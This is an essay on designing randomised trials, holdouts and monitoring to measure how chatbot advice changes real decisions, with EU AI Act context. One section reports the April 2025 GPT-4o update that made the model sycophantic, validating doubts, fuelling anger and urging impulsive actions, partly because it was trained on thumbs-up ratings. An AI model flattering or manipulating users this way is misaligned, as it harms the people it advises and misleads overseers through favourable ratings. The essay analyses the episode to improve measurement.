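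Suppose a lab adds a symptom checker to its chatbot. When someone describes a health problem, the checker recommends either seeing a doctor or waiting.

### Choosing the decision and stating the estimand

The lab should start with a decision that is recorded whether or not the person returns to the chatbot, such as a visit to a doctor or a support agent's approval of a refund. Leaving a partner creates no such record, and leaving a job shows up only in payroll records that a lab would struggle to get. The lab will therefore need follow-up surveys to cover some of the most personal advice.

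Next, the lab writes down its estimand. For the symptom checker, this could be the difference between two groups in the share who see a doctor within 14 days. Both groups are adults who describe non-emergency symptoms for the first time after the launch, but only one group has a chatbot that can show the checker's advice.

Specifying "14 days" in that sentence prevents an analyst from looking at 7, 14 and 30 days and reporting the best result. The comparison also needs to be specified, because people without the checker still have an ordinary chatbot that may tell them to see a doctor. The estimand is therefore the effect of adding the checker, which could be near zero even if people follow the chatbot's health advice closely. To measure the effect of the recommendation itself, the lab would need a control version that gives information without recommending anything.

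The checker will lead some people to see a doctor and others to stay home, so the lab needs a second estimand, the change in how often decisions match the checker's advice.

### Randomising the launch or keeping a holdout

Labs already release features in stages. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI* reports that OpenAI opened its health feature to a limited test group in January 2026 and later to all eligible US adults. If a lab randomly chooses which users get a feature first, the staged release becomes a randomised trial. The lab can do this with a feature flag, a software switch that turns a feature on for chosen accounts.

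The comparison ends when the last group gets the feature. To measure longer-term effects, the lab needs a holdout, a random group of users who continue without the feature. Sigerson and colleagues say typical experiments last between three days and three months. They know of at least seven platforms that have tested a single feature for three months or longer.

A short test can show the opposite of the long-term effect. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of the ranking rules that push down clickbait and similar material. After a month these users were more active than others, with about 0.4% more impressions (items shown to them), but after two years they were less active. Most participants in the workshop thought such reversals were rare. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. However, Sigerson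 and colleagues note that systematic public evidence is scarce and that companies choose which experiments to prolong. These results all concern platform activity, so they are weak evidence about how advice affects decisions over a year.

If the chatbot keeps changing during a long holdout, it is better to give both groups the current model and withhold only the checker. If the lab kept the holdout group on last year's model, the comparison would measure the combined effect of the checker and every update since, and the holdout group would miss safety improvements. The lab could also withdraw the checker from some users at staggered dates to see whether people had come to depend on it.

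### How many people the trial needs

Suppose 20% of people who describe symptoms see a doctor within 14 days without the checker, and the lab wants to detect a rise to 21%. With equal arms, the number of people in each is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²,

where *p*₀ is 0.20 and *p*₁ is 0.21. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The result is about 25,600 people per arm. An effect half as large would need about four times as many.

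That figure holds only if people decide independently, so a lab that sells the checker to hospitals and randomises clinicians has to correct for clustering. With 90 cases per clinician and an intraclass correlation of 0.02, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 89 × 0.02 = 2.78, so each arm needs about 71,000 cases, or 790 clinicians. Few customers are that large. A hospital group with 50 clinicians per arm could reliably detect only rises of about 4 percentage points or more. Doubling the cases per clinician would lower that minimum only to 3.7 points.

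Dilution can increase the required sample far more than clustering does. Suppose only 5% of users describe symptoms during the trial. If the lab compares all users, the 1-point effect shrinks to 0.05 points, because the other 95% add noise but no effect. The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so it grows by a factor of 1/0.05² = 400. If the lab can identify the 5% in both arms and compare only them, it has to enrol only 1/0.05 = 20 times as many users.

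| Situation | Multiplier | Needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone faces the decision | 1 | 25,600 people |
| 90 cases per clinician, correlation 0.02 | 2.78 | 71,000 cases |
| 5% of users face it, and the lab can identify them | 20 | 512,000 users |
| 5% of users face it, and the lab compares everyone | 400 | 10.2 million users |

The factor of 400 assumes that other users see doctors about as often as those who describe symptoms. The factor would be about 25 if only users who describe symptoms could have the outcome, because the other users would then add much less noise. One such outcome is an appointment for a problem that the user first described to the chatbot.

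A holdout can be smaller than either group in an evenly split trial because the group with the checker is so large that it adds almost no sampling error. About 12,600 people who describe symptoms would be enough, which means withholding the checker from some 250,000 users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 250,000 is 0.05% of that. A large lab has plenty of users for such a trial, but it would have difficulty finding out what they did.

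### Running shadow mode for the control group

The lab can easily identify the right 5% in the group with the checker, because the software logs when it gives advice. In the control group, the checker has to run in shadow mode, recording when it would have given advice without showing it. The lab can then compare people who got the advice with people who would have got it. The shadow-mode records also provide the data required for the second estimand.

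The comparison is fair only if having the checker doesn't affect who counts as describing symptoms. People who like it may come back with every minor ache, which would add milder cases to the arm that has the checker. Using only each person's first description of symptoms, before any advice appears, largely avoids this. The lab can also compare how many people describe symptoms in each arm. With 512,000 users per arm, about 25,600 in each should do so, and chance would produce a gap of more than about 430 only one time in 20.

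Shadow mode creates an ethical problem when the hidden advice is urgent. If the checker flags a possible stroke in someone in the control group, the lab would be withholding advice that could save that person's life. The trial therefore has to exclude emergencies and show urgent warnings to both groups, which is why the estimand covers only non-emergency symptoms.

### Linking the advice to outcomes

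An AI lab could get outcome data from a partner that already records it. TestingCatalog reports that hospital groups such as HCA Healthcare and Cedars-Sinai have begun using ChatGPT for Healthcare. These groups' records include referrals and admissions. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes an earlier partnership of this kind, a study in Kenya whose patients had individually agreed to let their data be used for research.

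The other source is users who agree to share their records. OpenAI's health feature already lets people connect medical records, but people who do so to get better answers haven't thereby agreed to research. The lab should ask for research consent before randomly assigning users to groups. If it asked afterwards, people who liked the checker might agree more often, and the groups would no longer be comparable. If one user in ten agrees, the holdout has to draw on about 2.5 million users instead of 250,000, and the result applies only to the sort of people who agree.

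A language model could also read later conversations for signs that someone saw a doctor, and a smaller set of medical records could be used to correct its mistakes. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach, called prediction-powered inference. Suppose the model labels 26% of the checker group and 22% of the control group as having seen a doctor. Records for a random subsample show that the model's rate is 5 points too high in the checker group and 3 points too high in the control group, perhaps because it mistakes a recommendation to see a doctor for a visit. The corrected rates are 21% and 19%, so the estimated effect is 2 points instead of 4. The correction adds its own sampling error, and it can mislead if the people with records volunteered instead of being chosen at random.

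### Fixing the analysis and publishing null results

Before anyone sees the outcomes, the lab should register the estimand, the sample size, the rule for identifying people who describe symptoms, the treatment of missing records and the date when the trial ends. If the lab tests ten unrelated outcomes and there are no real effects, the chance that at least one reaches the 5% level is 40%. Testing at five evenly spaced dates and stopping at the first significant result also raises the false-positive rate, from 5% to about 14%. Chou and colleagues mention anytime-valid inference as a remedy. It widens the intervals enough that analysts can look at the results whenever they like. A lab that wants to stop the trial quickly if the advice does harm needs a method like this.

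Publishing only significant results would exaggerate the effect of advice. Suppose the checker raises visits by 1 point and many labs test similar tools with 3,200 people per arm, which gives a standard error of about 1 point. About one lab in six would find a significant rise, and those labs would report an average rise of 2.5 points.

A null result is most useful when the trial was large. An estimate of 0.1 points from 25,600 people per arm has a confidence interval of roughly −0.6 to 0.8, which makes a 1-point rise unlikely. With 3,200 people per arm, the same estimate has an interval of about −1.9 to 2.1, which is consistent with a 1-point rise, a 1-point fall or no change. Publishing the interval lets readers tell these two results apart.

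### Using what labs already have

| What the lab has | Design | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Feature flags | Randomised trial or holdout | People with several accounts may see both versions |
| Model versions | Random routing, with the version as an instrument | Versions differ in more than their advice |
| Regional launches | Staggered rollout | Few regions, each with its own news and seasons |
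| Outage records | Outage study | People wait or use a rival |
| Enterprise customers | Trial that randomises staff or sites | Clustering, and training that arrives with the tool |
| Logged alternative answers | Comparison of answers to the same query | No group without advice |

A lab should consider feature flags first because they let it withhold the advice from a comparison group and choose the sample size. Regional launches provide weaker evidence, but a lab that has to launch by region can randomize the launch order and use many small regions instead of a few countries.

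Labs could learn more from outages than the researchers who studied stock trades did. A lab's servers may have logged who tried to ask a question while the service was down, and sometimes the question too. The lab could then identify who lost advice and avoid most of the dilution that comes from counting people who weren't seeking any. Where the questions were logged, the lab could run them through the model later to see what the advice would have been.

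A lab that didn't plan ahead can often still reconstruct what a system would have advised, provided it saved the query and its context. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) note in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* that providers have kept many older language models available for a time.

### What experimenters at AI companies agree and disagree on

*From More to Better* has 21 authors, including three from OpenAI, two from Anthropic, and others from Microsoft, Meta, Netflix and elsewhere. They write as practitioners, and the paper doesn't commit their employers to anything. It labels many of its main points with the authors' level of agreement.

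They describe screening ideas with simulations and offline tests, running live experiments on the promising ones, and using longer holdouts to measure cumulative effects. They also recommend running a new model on the same live queries as the current one while showing users only the current model's answers. This is an easy way to learn how the advice would change, but it doesn't measure how users' decisions would change.

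Some think that controlled rollouts and similar existing tools are still adequate for AI products, while others want richer evidence, such as screenshots, user reports and human review, because averages miss some failures. The existing tools seem sufficient for comparing the effects of advice, since random assignment works as well for a chatbot as for a web page. Deciding what to count as a good outcome is harder, and human review could help with that.

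They also disagree about whether simulated users can replace real ones, and the research they cite is mixed. One set of "digital twins", language models built to answer like particular people, predicted individuals' answers better than chance but reproduced only some of the experimental patterns found in humans. Newer models may do better, which a lab could test by having a model predict the results of trials it has never seen. Until such predictions prove reliable, simulated patients are a poor way to estimate how many real patients will see a doctor.

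Researchers also disagree about the growing number of metrics. Some focus on the infrastructure for running many evaluations, and others on how each metric relates to a company's main goals, such as long-term retention and revenue. A lab that kept only the metrics tied to those goals might well stop measuring whether its advice sends the right people to a doctor.

The group agreed that it is worth recording what each experiment tested and how people interpreted it, and the paper recommends including inconclusive and abandoned ideas. They disagreed about requiring written hypotheses in advance, which some said would produce false precision and careless answers from annoyed colleagues. That objection is reasonable for thousands of small product tests but weaker for a few costly trials of advice, where writing down the estimand takes an afternoon.

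Chou and colleagues also warn that reweighting cannot recover effects on tasks missing from an experiment. For example, a trial of the symptom checker in July will contain little advice about flu, however many users it enrols.

### The sycophancy update of April 2025

An experiment can give favourable results because it measures the wrong thing, as happened with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model try to please users, including by validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

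Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The results suggested people liked the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and it decided to launch the model. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

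Someone who wants to hear that resigning tomorrow is a good idea may well give a thumbs up to an answer that agrees. OpenAI's update had also added thumbs ratings as a reward in training. The company was therefore testing the model partly on a signal it had trained the model to improve, which made good ratings weaker evidence. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

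A trial of decisions might not have caught the problem in time either, because few users ask about resigning in any given week and the consequences take weeks to appear. Measuring the advice would have been much faster. Suppose the old version endorsed users' risky plans in 30% of relevant conversations and the new one in 40%. Detecting that difference would take about 350 of these conversations with each version, while detecting a 1-point change in decisions would take 25,600 people per arm. A lab could run this check before every launch and keep the larger trials for kinds of advice that have changed or carry high stakes.

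The lab should also run the check on the finished release. OpenAI reports that each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but that the changes may have caused the problem in combination.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to testers' doubts and block launches over behaviour even when A/B results look good. These changes are sensible, but none of the ones it listed measures what users did next. Nobody has shown how many people acted on the model's encouragement during those few days, so the episode is strong evidence of a gap in measurement but gives little indication of how much harm was done.

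### Consent and withheld advice

People may object to being part of an experiment on whether they see a doctor. One reply is that launching the checker changes people's decisions anyway, and randomising who gets it first only lets the lab find out how. This reply is persuasive when both groups get something the lab would have been willing to give everyone. It doesn't justify giving some people advice that the lab believes is worse, or linking anyone's medical records without asking them.

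When a lab launches an ordinary feature to a random subset of users, a general notice that it tests features, with a way to opt out, seems enough. If the decision being studied is serious, or the lab collects outcomes from outside the product, it should ask users for specific consent and have an independent ethics committee review the plan.

The lab can estimate the harm from withholding useful advice. If the checker raises visits by 1 percentage point, a holdout with 12,600 people who describe symptoms means about 126 fewer visits, some of which would have mattered. If the lab launches without a holdout and the checker is wrong to change those decisions, the same 1-point change among 25 million people (5% of 500 million) affects 250,000. The case for a holdout is therefore strong while the lab doesn't know whether the advice helps, but it weakens as evidence accumulates, so the lab should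 set an end date and a rule for stopping early. Sigerson and colleagues also count the engineering work of maintaining a second version as a drawback.

### Privacy and the size of the sample

Linking records can reveal more than the trial needs. To estimate an intention-to-treat effect among all users, a health system needs only a list of identifiers and each person's group. It can count the visits in each group and return two totals, and no conversation leaves the lab. But this comparison needs 400 times the sample of one limited to people who described symptoms. To run the smaller comparison, the lab has to tell the health system who described symptoms, which is itself sensitive information.

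The lab could send its list, and the health system its visit records, to an independent body that matches them and releases only totals. This keeps the smaller sample without giving either side the other's data, though people have to trust that body. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, protects data used within the healthcare system, and OpenAI argues that companies offering health tools outside that system should also protect data strongly and give users control. A study that links data from inside and outside the system should meet the stricter standard throughout.

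### Commercial incentives and outside access

A lab has reasons not to measure whether its AI's advice changes decisions. Evidence of an effect might expose the lab to lawsuits when the advice is wrong, and finding no effect would weaken its sales pitch. Labs also benefit from good results, so they are most likely to publish the trials with flattering outcomes. Registering trials publicly helps because outsiders can see which ones the lab never reported. Registration works better if an outside group holds the outcome data and has the right to publish the results regardless of what the lab thinks of them.

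Outsiders can run some experiments without a lab's cooperation. For example, the UK AI Security Institute paid its own participants to talk to GPT-4o. But outsiders can't randomise what ordinary users see, and Athey, Imbens and Ji note that academics rarely get data from companies' large experiments. Regulators could in principle require access, and the European Union has gone furthest towards this.

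### Monitoring duties under EU law

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout the systems' lifetime, as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* sets out. The European Commission's *AI Act* includes CV sorting, exam scoring and credit scoring among its examples of high-risk uses, but not personal advice from a general chatbot.

This monitoring is meant to check that a system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Systems already on the market when the requirements take effect are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply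 by 2 August 2030. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

The article does not require a comparison with decisions made without the system, so a provider could apparently comply by tracking accuracy and complaints without measuring how the advice changes decisions. The guidance could change practice by recommending shadow mode and randomised launches for systems that advise people.

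Organisations that use high-risk systems will also have to monitor them and keep logs for at least six months, as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* explains. Six months is long enough to study referrals but too short to study loan defaults or reoffending, which would require keeping the records of advice for longer.

Makers of general-purpose models face separate rules, which took effect in August 2025 and have been enforceable by the Commission since August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the voluntary code for complying with these rules lists harmful manipulation as a risk needing particular attention, and post-market monitoring as one way to analyse it. A randomised measure of how a chatbot changes decisions would be good evidence on that risk. The code also gives phased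 access as an example of a safety measure, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, and a company that phases access could randomise which users get it first.

The 2026 regulation also lets the EU's AI Office order companies it supervises to give access to their systems, explain them and retain data. The office can appoint independent experts to help, who might be able to check a lab's measurements. But the office may use the information only for the purposes of the Act, and these powers don't give academics data for research, so publication will still depend largely on the labs.
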